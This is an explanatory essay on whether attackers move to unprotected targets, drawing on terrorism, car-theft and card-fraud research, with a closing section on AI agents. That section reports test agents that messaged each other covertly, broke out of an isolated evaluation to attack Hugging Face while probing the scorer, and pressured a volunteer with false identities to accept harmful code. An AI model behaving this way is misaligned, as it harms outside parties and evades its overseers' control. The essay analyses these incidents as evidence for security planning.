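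That may be reasonable for Iowa's own budget, since an attack that moves to Illinois doesn't harm Iowa. But a national planner who added up such estimates from fifty states would count savings that never occur. The simplification hardly affects the choice of projects in Iowa, because the two kinds of attack account for less than 0.1% of the state's expected losses by Akbari and MacKenzie's figures.

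### When each owner decides alone

Displacement gives owners a reason to buy protection even when that protection does nothing for society. In *The calculus of dissent*, Sandler and Lapan (1988) modelled a terrorist group that attacks one of two targets or neither, while each target sets its own level of protection. Each target's protection makes an attack on the other more likely. The targets therefore tend to spend too much on deterrence in domestic terrorism, though in transnational terrorism they may spend too much or too little. Better information about what the terrorists want can increase the waste if the targets don't coordinate.

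Suppose each of the ten equal sites has its own owner. Without walls, each site faces a 1% yearly chance of attack. The first owner to build a wall sends the attacker elsewhere and avoids an expected loss of $1 million a year, worth $20 million over the life of the wall. The private ratio is 6.7, but society saves nothing. As more owners build, the risk concentrates on those who haven't. When only two sites have no wall, each faces a 5% yearly chance, and the private ratio of the next wall is 33.

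In this case the race leaves society better off, because the ten walls together have a benefit–cost ratio of 6. But if each wall cost $25 million, ten would cost $250 million and save only $180 million. Society would be better off without them, yet either of the last two owners would still spend $25 million to avoid a loss worth $100 million. Mathews and Lowenberg cite laboratory experiments in which participants overspent on deterrence, as such models predict.

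Bier suggests that insurance could reduce this waste. An insurer that covers many buildings pays whichever one is attacked, so it gains less than a single owner does from protection that only moves the attack next door. When protection mainly displaces attacks, owners without insurance may protect themselves too much, although economists usually worry about insured owners doing too little. Computer viruses are different because a firm that keeps a virus out of its own machines also keeps it from spreading to others, so each firm has too little reason to spend on protection.

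### Leaving some targets open

A government responsible for every site would count losses both at the site the attacker leaves and at the one it attacks instead. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) modelled such a government (Bier's paper of the same title is a less technical summary). Their attacker can strike only one target. The government doesn't know how much the attacker values each target, but it chooses how likely an attack on each is to succeed. The attacker sees those choices and strikes the target for which value multiplied by the chance of success is highest.

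The government is unsure what the attacker wants, so it can't predict exactly when more protection at one site would make the attacker switch to another. In its estimate, adding protection gradually lowers the chance of an attack at that site and raises it elsewhere. The displacement share d in the government's calculation can therefore lie between 0 and 1 even when the attacker is fully strategic.

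Bier and colleagues prove that the best plan sometimes leaves a target unprotected, even if an attack on it would certainly succeed. This happens when the target is worth much less than the others and the budget is tight, as with the $10 million site in the example. They also prove that protecting a target beyond some level can push so much risk onto other targets that total expected losses rise, in which case the government would refuse the extra protection even if it cost nothing.

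Bier uses these results to criticise US homeland security grants in the years after 2001. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for terrorism preparedness, and about 40% of the total was distributed in equal shares regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state said the county was getting equipment it wouldn't use and that Seattle needed more. Bier argues that such spending can waste money and, by protecting minor targets, push attacks towards major ones. The claim about waste is more convincing, because equipment in rural Washington would not have diverted any attacks if terrorists had no plans to attack there.

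Mathews and Lowenberg studied a similar two-target model in which attackers can also choose not to attack. When the government hardens target A, some attackers who would have struck A strike B instead, and others give up. Switching to B lowers the true ratio, while giving up helps preserve it. If every likely attacker strongly prefers A, a little more protection there doesn't change anyone's choice and only reduces the damage, so the static ratio is right. In the unequal example, this holds for the first 10% of protection at the $100 million site, after which the attacker prefers the $90 million site.

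### Attackers who try harder

An attacker can respond without changing targets, by putting more or less effort into the same attack. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled this response. One of their examples uses the following formula, where e is the attacker's effort, s is the defender's spending and the 1 stands for the security the target already has:

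**Chance of damage = e / (10 × (e + s + 1))**

The attacker weighs the value of success against the effort required. If the target is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker and the defender spends nothing, the attacker does best by putting in about 6.1 units, and the chance of damage is 8.6%. If the defender then spends 11.5 units, an analyst who assumes the attacker's effort stays at 6.1 would predict a 3.3% chance of damage. But the attacker now does best by putting in 12.5 units, about twice as much, and the chance of damage falls only to 5%. The spending therefore prevents about two-thirds as much damage as the analyst predicted, so a benefit–cost ratio calculated as 6 under the fixed-effort assumption would actually be 4.

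The same formula gives the opposite result for a less attractive target. If success is worth only 25 units to the attacker, the attacker starts with an effort of about 0.6 and a 3.7% chance of doing damage. Spending 1.5 units on mitigation then leaves the attacker worse off at any level of effort than not attacking, so the attacker stops. The static analyst would have predicted a fall only to 1.9%. The spending therefore prevents about twice as much damage as the static estimate, and the ratio rises from 6 to about 12.

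Zhuang and Bier offer the model for its qualitative lessons and don't recommend using its numbers for specific decisions. Partially protecting a target that attackers badly want tends to return less than the static ratio, because attackers will offset some of the protection, while protecting a target that barely interests them tends to return more. In this example, stopping all attacks on the valuable target would cost 49 units, and Zhuang and Bier note that complete deterrence isn't always worth the cost.

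### One system with many ways in

The weakest-link problem is most severe when the targets are parts of one system and a breach of any part compromises the whole. If an attacker breaches one of ten separately walled sites, the other nine are still protected, but one unlocked door lets an attacker into a building even if its other nine doors are locked.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, restate a standard result for this case. Two players with fixed average budgets spread their effort over n points of entry, and the defender succeeds only by matching or exceeding the attacker's effort at every one. The attacker's relative strength, α, is the number of points times the attacker's budget, divided by the defender's budget. When both sides play as well as they can:

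**Defender's chance of success = 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is more than 1**

If the attacker and defender have equal budgets and there is one point of entry, the defender succeeds half the time. With ten points, the defender's chance falls to 5%. The defender would need ten times the attacker's budget to get back to 50%, and fifty times to reach 90%. The attacker has the advantage because the defender must cover every point, while the attacker can concentrate on one chosen at random.

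In this model, closing half the points of entry has the same effect on α as doubling the defender's budget. A static analysis of a single point of entry would miss this, because the value of protecting it depends on all the others.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extend the model to a system that faces several types of attack, such as phishing, malware and ransomware. The attacker needs a separate resource for each type, but the defender can assign some resources to more than one, with varying effectiveness. They find the exact chance of success for two types, and upper and lower limits for more than two. All these versions assume that the attacker keeps attacking however poor the odds, so they can't show deterrence.

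### When protection stops the attacks

Deterrence occurs when an attacker doesn't attempt an attack because defence has made it too costly or too unlikely to succeed. The ten-site examples ruled this out by assuming an attack every ten years whatever the government did. Bier relaxes this assumption by giving the attacker an opportunity cost, which includes the resources an attack uses up, the retaliation it may bring and what the attacker could have done instead. The attacker attacks only if the expected value of doing so is higher than that cost.

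Suppose the attacker strikes only when the expected damage is more than $50 million. If ten equal sites each have a $1 million wall, the expected damage at any of them is at most $40 million, so the attacks stop. The static calculation assumes that each wall prevents 60% of the loss, which gives a ratio of 12. The walls actually prevent all of it, saving $10 million a year for a total cost of $10 million, which gives a ratio of 20. The static ratio is too low because it still counts damage from attacks that no longer happen. This error is larger when the protection is weaker. For a wall that stops 90% of the damage, full deterrence raises the ratio only from 6 to 6.7.

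The low walls are enough to stop the attacks, so a government that builds $3 million walls at all ten sites spends an extra $20 million for no benefit. Against floods, the second million spent at each site still had a marginal ratio of 5.

Deterrence can also make it unnecessary to protect every site. In the unequal example, suppose the attacker strikes only where it expects more than $55 million of damage. Each of the first four $3 million walls diverts the attacker to the next-largest site and has a ratio of 6.7. The fifth wall protects the $60 million site, and the five smaller sites are then safe without walls because none is worth attacking. This wall ends a loss of $6 million a year and has a ratio of 40. Together, the five walls cost $15 million and save $200 million, a ratio of 13.

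Mathews and Lowenberg find the same kind of jump in their model when the government knows what the terrorists want. Just below the level of security that stops all attacks, the government still expects substantial losses, and a tiny increase in spending removes them entirely. An average ratio for the whole programme does not show this jump, and anyone relying on a marginal ratio measured just before it would wrongly conclude that more spending was pointless.

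A higher opportunity cost for the attacker doesn't always justify more protection. Suppose there are 65 equal sites and one attack every ten years, and walls at all of them would cost $195 million. If the attacker strikes however little damage they expect, the walls save $180 million and aren't worth building. If the attacker needs to expect more than $20 million of damage, the walls stop the attacks and save $200 million, slightly more than they cost. If the attacker needs to expect more than $100 million, they wouldn't strike even without walls, so the walls save nothing. Bier gives friendly countries as a real example of this last case. Each would lose so much by attacking the other that neither spends much on defence against it.

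### What decides between displacement and deterrence

Displacement and deterrence both depend on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who doesn't know about the wall at the $100 million site will strike there anyway and usually fail, so the static ratio of 60 is correct until the attacker finds out or guesses. Hidden protection also can't deter anyone. In Zhuang and Bier's model, a defender can sometimes stop all attacks on a target that attackers want by spending openly, but never by spending in secret.

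Bier and colleagues prove that in their model the government does at least as well by revealing its defences as by hiding them. It can always announce the plan it would have followed in secret, and it may find a better one that steers the attacker towards less valuable targets. But the proof assumes that the government can divide protection as finely as it likes, that extra protection brings diminishing returns, and that the attacker already knows what each target is worth.

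Bier describes cases where these assumptions fail. An air marshal can't be split between flights, so if there are too few for every flight, keeping secret which flights have one is better than disclosing it. A hacker who doesn't know which computer holds the valuable files may waste time on a decoy. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge, so visible protection attracts them.

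Switching costs can also keep an attacker from moving to another site, but only if they are large. With ten equal sites, an attacker who finds a $3 million wall can do $10 million of damage there or $100 million at the site next door. Staying is the better choice only if moving costs the attacker the equivalent of more than $90 million of damage. A smaller switching cost can be enough to prevent the attack if the attacker also needs a minimum return. If that minimum is $20 million and moving costs the equivalent of $85 million, neither site is worth attacking, so a single wall protects them all.

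Not every attacker makes these comparisons. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) dropped the usual assumption that attackers are fully strategic. If half of all attackers chose the least protected of the ten equal sites and half struck at random, each of the first nine walls would have a ratio of 3 and the tenth would have a ratio of 33. In *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets using a Game Theoretic Model*, Liu, Di and colleagues (2019) assumed that the attacker usually chooses the better options but sometimes makes mistakes. Under both assumptions, only some attacks move to other sites, so early walls keep some of their value.

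Displacement occurs because the attacker's budget is too small to strike every site. Suppose instead that attackers are so numerous that each of the ten equal sites is attacked every ten years. A wall at one site doesn't divert attackers to the others, because those sites already have attackers of their own. Each of the ten walls then saves $9 million a year and has a benefit–cost ratio of 60.

Zhuang and Bier prove a general version of this. If neither side has a budget limit, each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, and both sides care only about the average outcome, then protecting one target doesn't affect the contest at any other. An attacker with a large budget does more total damage but also gives the defender a better return on each site. Hausken's *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (2014) identifies conditions in which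 a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget prefers to spend less and accept a higher chance of a successful attack on each of two assets.

The number of targets matters most when the attacker can strike only one. If all the sites are equal, protecting every one of them against one attack every ten years saves $180 million, whether there are ten sites or a thousand, but the cost rises by $3 million with each site. The average ratio is 6 for ten sites, 2 for thirty and 1 for sixty. If there are more than sixty, the government should leave them all unprotected. Against floods, the sixtieth wall would still have a ratio of 6, because each new site adds its own flood risk.

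Bier and colleagues prove that a government facing enough identical targets should defend none of them. Protection is then worthwhile only if attackers care about a few targets and won't settle for the rest. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than 100 storeys. It could remove the threat if terrorists want to destroy a few famous towers, but it would do almost nothing for society if they would accept a building of 99 storeys. The owners of the tallest buildings would still want it even then.

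A longer list of targets can also change which threat is worth defending against. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with a single target spends the whole budget protecting it from terrorists. With a second target that terrorists want more, the defender protects that one from terrorists and the first only from natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening many separate targets against terrorists loses value compared with preparing for natural disasters or for all hazards at once. Their conclusion doesn't extend to intelligence or border security, which can stop an attacker whatever the target.

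## Do real adversaries move to what is left unprotected?

In theory, the true return on a wall can be zero or can exceed its static benefit–cost ratio, depending on how attackers respond. The share of attacks that move to other targets therefore has to come from records of what attackers did. Researchers who have looked for displacement among terrorists, thieves and card fraudsters usually find that only some of the attacks move. They also find the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which attacks on unprotected targets decrease too. The clearest claim of complete displacement concerns terrorists who used to hijack aircraft.

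### Metal detectors and embassy walls

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings became much rarer. The economist William Landes documented the drop in 1978, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But a count of hijackings doesn't show what would-be hijackers did next.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also counted other attacks, sorting transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 by method and quarter. They estimated how the number of attacks by each method rose and fell with the others, and whether any of six government policies had changed their level. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside,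 increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, presumably because diplomats still had to leave the building.

The University of Alabama, where Enders worked, reports that terrorists replaced hijackings with other complex attacks about one for one. That implies a displacement share, d, of 1. The detectors could still have been worthwhile if the replacement attacks did less harm. If each did a quarter as much harm as a hijacking, a static benefit–cost ratio of 6 would fall to 4.5.

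Nobody has measured r, the relative harm of the moved attacks, for this case, and its value depends on whether one counts people endangered or people killed. A hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers, while a kidnapping usually involves only a few people. But many hijackings ended without a death, and an assassination always kills someone. According to the NSF, the US science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that attackers' shift from facilities to people may have meant fewer incidents but more harm to people.

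The one-for-one figure is also uncertain because other things changed in 1973. That February, Cuba agreed to punish or send back hijackers of US planes, many of whom wanted to go there. Complete displacement is plausible for the political groups that Enders and Sandler studied, but not for hijackers in general, since a fugitive who wants to reach Havana gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat.

Later reviews give stronger evidence that hijackings fell than that terrorists moved to other kinds of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, describes a 2006 review in which Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security in the early 1970s and found that hijackings fell. They found no recent evaluations of the measures that airports added after 2001. Public Safety Canada, the Canadian security ministry, summarises a systematic review that found that metal detectors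 may have led terrorists to other kinds of attack. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. Researchers who followed the groups that had attacked aviation before 1973 found that attacks shifted to some methods, targets and weapons, while the benefits of protection spread to others.

### After September 2001

Displacement can also cross borders. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, tested whether new security in rich countries after September 11, 2001 had shifted terrorist attacks to poorer ones. They used a database of more than 12,500 transnational incidents from 1968 to 2003, grouped by the income and region of the country where each attack began. They allowed for the rise of fundamentalist terrorism from 1979 and the end of the Cold War.

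They found no general shift from rich countries to poor ones, although attacks with American casualties did move that way. The shift between regions was clearer, with attacks, especially those on US targets, moving from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia. None of the later attacks on US targets took place on American soil, so they concluded that homeland security had "secured America, but not necessarily Americans".

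Displacement is only one explanation for that pattern. The data include only nine quarters after September 2001, and the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan and then Iraq during that period. Enders and Sandler acknowledge that the invasion of Afghanistan and the wider "war on terror" created new grievances, which could have increased attacks on Americans in those regions even if no airport had changed its security. Rich countries also already had few transnational attacks by 2001, so a shift in attacks from rich to poorer countries would be hard to detect.

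Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested the more specific claim that hardening targets inside the United States would increase attacks on US targets abroad. The evidence didn't support it. They concluded that the security measures had a large influence on targets both inside and outside the country, which points to diffusion. This result is compatible with the regional shift if attacks on Americans abroad moved between regions without becoming more common. But Enders and Sandler also found some increase in attacks on US targets in poor, middle-income and rich countries, so the two studies seem to disagree about at least the first two years.

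### Attackers who stay and adapt

Counting attacks on other targets misses the attackers who keep to the protected target and find a way past its defenses. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (Jackson, Chalk and colleagues, 2007), a report for the research institute RAND, examines how four sets of groups dealt with defensive technology: Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom.

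Some groups changed how they operated. The Tamil Tigers used suicide bombers who didn't fit the profile guards were looking for, and Jemaah Islamiyah forged documents to keep crossing borders. Others changed their technology. Palestinian groups, for example, adopted new weapons to keep attacking despite Israeli defences. Groups also moved their operations to places without the defence, or tried to destroy it.

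The correction for displacement covers only attacks that move elsewhere. The other responses reduce the protection at the original site, so an analyst who finds no extra attacks elsewhere and sets d to zero can still overestimate the return. For example, a checkpoint might stop 90% of bombers when it opens but only 45% once the group has learned to disguise them. Even if no attacks move, a static benefit–cost ratio of 6 would then fall to 3.

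Jackson and colleagues want cost–benefit analyses to include this risk. They also want planners to compare the cost of a defence with what terrorists would spend to get around it, because a group that can learn the method from another may spend very little. They add that a group forced to adapt may become more dangerous.

These four cases show that groups can adapt, but not how often defences fail in this way, because all four involve capable groups in long conflicts. A group that collapsed when it first met a serious defence would have left researchers much less to study.

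### Local crime

Terrorist attacks are rare, so a few incidents can change the result of a study. Local crime provides far more data. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier with measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. They could check 102 of the evaluations for displacement, where crime shifts to something the measures don't cover, or diffusion, where crime falls there too. Of the 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crimes that moved nearby with the crimes prevented, and in those, any displacement tended to be smaller than the gain at the protected place.

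The first result, 0.26, is the share of observations with any sign of displacement, so it doesn't measure how many crimes moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which provides the evaluations online, says two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. It advises readers to use the percentages only as a general guide. Each evaluation contributed between five and six observations on average, so the 574 observations provide much less independent evidence than 574 separate evaluations would.

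Research on policing has found similar results. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed operations in which police concentrated on small areas. In most cases crime also fell in the surrounding zone, though they could not test that pattern statistically. They concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and less likely than a spread of benefits to nearby areas. A later review of 43 quasi-experiments in larger areas also found that displacement was uncommon.

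Extra police patrols can also reduce crime in neighbouring areas. Offenders don't know exactly where the patrols end, so some of them avoid the whole neighbourhood. And if police arrest a burglar who works on both sides of the boundary, both areas benefit.

### The same car tracker, hidden and recognisable

Two studies of the same device illustrate how much it matters what offenders can see. Lojack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. If the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely and searchers follow the signal. According to the company, searchers recover 90% of the cars within 24 hours of the report. In Mexico, owners recovered only 48% of stolen vehicles in general.

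Lojack, a tracking device for cars, began in Massachusetts in 1986. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car revealed the device, so a thief was just as likely to steal a car with a tracker as one without. Any fall in thefts due to Lojack therefore had to benefit car owners in general, not just Lojack customers. Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this to measure diffusion in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

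Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities with Lojack trackers and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes changed little. They estimated that an additional tracker in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits, so people bought too few trackers.

*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived. Those declines include the effects of everything else that happened in those cities.

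This is consistent with Zhuang and Bier's result that a defender can't deter attackers by spending in secret, because the only secret was which cars had trackers. Thieves could know that some cars had them, so every theft carried a risk of leading the police to the thief.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack. Under an exclusive agreement, Ford installed it at no extra charge in certain new models, starting with the Windstar minivan in 2001, and its dealers advertised this heavily. The programme covered four states, an area that includes Mexico City and Guadalajara. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to track theft risk by model, state and model year. The table gives the paper's estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors.

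| Insured cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with trackers, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models without trackers, in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%. The second group was much smaller, so the rise offset only 18% of the fall. The thieves were taking the same models, so r is probably close to 1. The displacement correction then reduces a static ratio of 6 to 4.9.

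That ratio is for Mexico as a whole. For the four states with trackers, the ratio is still 6, because the extra thefts happened in other states. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests making higher levels of government responsible for highly mobile crimes, because a state government has no reason to count the cars stolen across its border.

The 18% figure holds only if thieves did not turn to other models. The central estimate is that thefts of other models in the four states fell, which would mean diffusion. But the range is wide enough to include an increase of 165 thefts a year, more than the trackers prevented. In that case, the true ratio would be negative. Convictions for theft of all kinds rose by about 10% in the four states. Some thieves may have turned to stealing other things, or Lojack may have helped police catch car thieves, but the increase could also be due to chance.

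The two countries differ in more than the visibility of the trackers, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the difference in who gains is what we would expect. The owners of protected cars benefit when thieves can recognise those cars, and some of the risk moves to other people, whereas hidden trackers spread the benefit to everyone and the owners get little of it.

Hidden trackers may also reduce thefts when only a few cars have them. Gonzalez-Navarro reports that Ayres and Levitt estimated a 60% drop in thefts with trackers in 2% of cars. In Mexico, only 60% of owners renewed the recovery service after the free first year, and thieves couldn't tell which owners had. Thefts were 51% lower in a car's first year on the road and still 44% lower in its second.

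### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment cards provide another test because banks record losses by type of fraud. The chip in a card generates a new code for each purchase, which makes the card almost impossible to copy. The chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the merchant never sees the card.

Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that remote fraud rose significantly in many countries immediately after they introduced chip cards in the 2000s. She measures it as a share of remote spending, so the growth of online shopping doesn't explain the increase. She attributes the increase to fraudsters changing targets when counterfeiting became harder. By 2021, counterfeit fraud in France and Australia had fallen to around 0.1 cents per $100 of in-person spending. Remote fraud stayed above 20 cents per $100 of remote spending until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France,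 though it was already falling as banks and merchants adopted better checks.

The United States switched to chip cards later, and the same pattern didn't appear. In October 2015, card networks gave merchants a reason to install chip terminals by making those without them liable for some fraud. Remote debit card fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. By 2019 it was about 21 cents, so it rose more slowly after the switch (about 1 cent a year) than before it (about 1.3 cents a year).

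The total amount stolen grew much faster, but that is weak evidence of displacement. Remote spending with these cards increased from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so remote fraud would have grown fivefold even if the fraud rate had stayed the same.

As an upper estimate, displaced fraud made up about a fifth of remote debit fraud on these networks in 2019. This assumes that the rate would have stayed at its 2015 level without chips, so that the extra 4 cents were all displaced fraud. If the rate would have kept rising at its earlier pace, none of the growth was due to displacement. The lower figure seems more plausible, because American counterfeiters had little need to switch to remote fraud.

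Hayashi's other briefing for the Kansas City Fed shows why. On the same networks, counterfeit debit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. Criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that a terminal would read the stripe instead. But on debit networks that traditionally require a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7 cents.

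The card industry's own figures are more favourable. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* (2019) reports Visa data showing that counterfeit losses fell by 62% across all US merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at those with chip terminals. Hayashi's rates cover a longer period and only debit cards, which may explain some of the difference.

Visa's figures suggest that some counterfeit fraud may also have moved to merchants that hadn't upgraded. Counterfeit losses fell by only 62% overall, so if the merchants that upgraded had accounted for more than about 71% of those losses in 2015, losses at the other merchants must have risen. Petrol stations were an obvious target, since the card networks didn't make them liable for counterfeit fraud until October 2020.

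### Why people often stay put

Moving to a new target takes extra effort or risk, and how much varies from one offender to another. Suppose stealing a particular car near home is worth $1,000 to one thief and $500 to another, after allowing for the risk of arrest. If the nearest unprotected car of that kind is in another state, and getting it costs an extra $600 in travel, time and risk, the first thief goes and the second doesn't. Half of the thefts move, although both thieves are making sensible choices.

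Part of the difficulty of moving is that a thief needs time to learn where people in the new area leave their cars, how quickly the police arrive and which roads lead out. In Mexico, thefts of the Ford models rose by 156% in the nearest third of the states without trackers, all within 320 kilometres of a state that had them. Gonzalez-Navarro found no statistically clear increase farther away.

Skills and contacts also tie offenders to one kind of crime. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks that the trade in stolen parts drove much of the theft he studied. A thief with a buyer for Ford parts will look for another Ford rather than a different make. Someone who makes counterfeit cards has equipment and accomplices that are of little use for online fraud, so they will probably look for shops that still accept the magnetic stripe before learning another kind of crime.

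Some offenders act out of habit or when they happen to see an opportunity. A teenager who would have taken an unlocked bicycle on the way home may not look for another if the owner locks it. In such cases prevention eliminates the crime, because the offender had no plan to carry out against another target.

Fear of arrest also discourages moving. Strangers attract attention, and each trip to inspect a new target is another chance to be noticed. Enders and Sandler make a similar point about terrorists, who can blend in and find support close to home, and can attack foreigners there without crossing guarded borders. An arrest also prevents an offender from moving to another target.

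These obstacles matter less to a committed group, which can divide the search for a target among its members, wait for months and accept risks that would deter a thief. It may also care more about the political effect than the method, so a kidnapping can serve the same purpose as a hijacking. That would explain why terrorists apparently replaced hijackings one for one, while car thieves in Mexico replaced fewer than one in five of the thefts they gave up.

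### Displacement that studies miss

Critics of the crime research argue that displacement is easy to overlook because it spreads thinly over many places. In the Mexican data, the extra 22 thefts a year are a large increase over the 42 that these Ford models had before. But they add only 2.5% to the 866 insured thefts a year in the states without trackers, and nobody would have noticed them in that total. Gonzalez-Navarro found them because he had a reason to look at those cars.

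Most evaluations of local policing look at a zone around the protected area. Their defenders reasonably argue that moving takes effort, so most displaced crime should stay close. That argument works better for street crime than for organised car theft, where a thief may have a truck and a buyer two hundred kilometres away. A study of places can also miss a change in the type of crime. Almost half of the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers collected offered no way to check for displacement.

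Displacement also exaggerates the benefit when researchers compare protected places with unprotected ones, a problem that doesn't arise with dunes and hurricanes. If Gonzalez-Navarro had compared the Ford models in the four states with the same models elsewhere, the 48% fall in theft in those states and the 52% rise elsewhere would have looked like a 66% reduction. He avoided this by comparing each group with its own past. With that method, though, other changes that happened at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the trackers if his allowance for local trends didn't capture them.

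Crime can rise elsewhere for reasons other than displacement. On the debit networks that usually require a PIN, remote fraud quadrupled from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015, mostly before the switch to chips. If the switch had come two years earlier, the rise would have looked like clear displacement. The opposite mistake is just as easy when crime is falling everywhere. The streets around a protected area also become safer, and an evaluator may attribute this to a diffusion of benefits from the new cameras.

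## Would a rogue AI agent be harder to deflect than a human attacker?

Human attackers often stay with the targets they know because moving takes time and effort and adds risk. That is probably why fewer than one in five of the prevented car thefts in Mexico moved to other states. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out long computer tasks step by step. If it can switch targets with almost no time, effort or risk, it will redirect more of its blocked attacks, and a static benefit–cost ratio will overstate the return on protection by more than it does for thieves.

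Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that an AI agent attacking computers can search for weak points more cheaply than a person and has a wider range of skills. The threat of prison also doesn't deter it. But it needs computing power, and whoever owns the servers can shut it down. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests run with the usual safeguards loosened, so it is a better guide to what agents can do than to how often they would do it.

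### Two tests that spilled over

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

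The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were trying to look up answers to the test. METR concluded they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI, had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused,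 and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five AI models stayed in bounds. These percentages are rough because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

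### When the assigned target was impossible

The OpenAI incident gives a crude measure of displacement, because some of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. An agent with an impossible task is like an attacker whose target has perfect protection. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

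Even so, most agents with blocked tasks don't seem to have attacked anyone else. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 of them had an unsolved task, and the 700 attackers were at most 16% of that group. That is close to the 18% for car thieves in Mexico. But the 16% is an average over several models, and one research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. The share of that model's blocked agents that attacked could have been much higher.

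The agents also didn't decide independently. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped their own work and joined in. METR found that 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and that more than 90% of them took part. The displacement share was low among agents as a whole but close to 1 among those in contact with each other, so a planner who used the average would miss the risk from connected agents.

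The attacks that moved to another target also did more harm than the blocked ones would have done, because success against a practice program in a test would have hurt nobody, while the attack on Hugging Face hit a real company.

### The cost of finding a weak point

A car thief needs time to learn about a new target, but on computer networks this has become cheap. When AISI tested its own research systems, one model found a multi-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI has since closed the route.

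AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at a set of shorter, self-contained challenges cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. It recommends judging attackers' costs by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If an attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, a success costs $200. That is far too little to stop an attacker in the earlier ten-site example from leaving a walled site.

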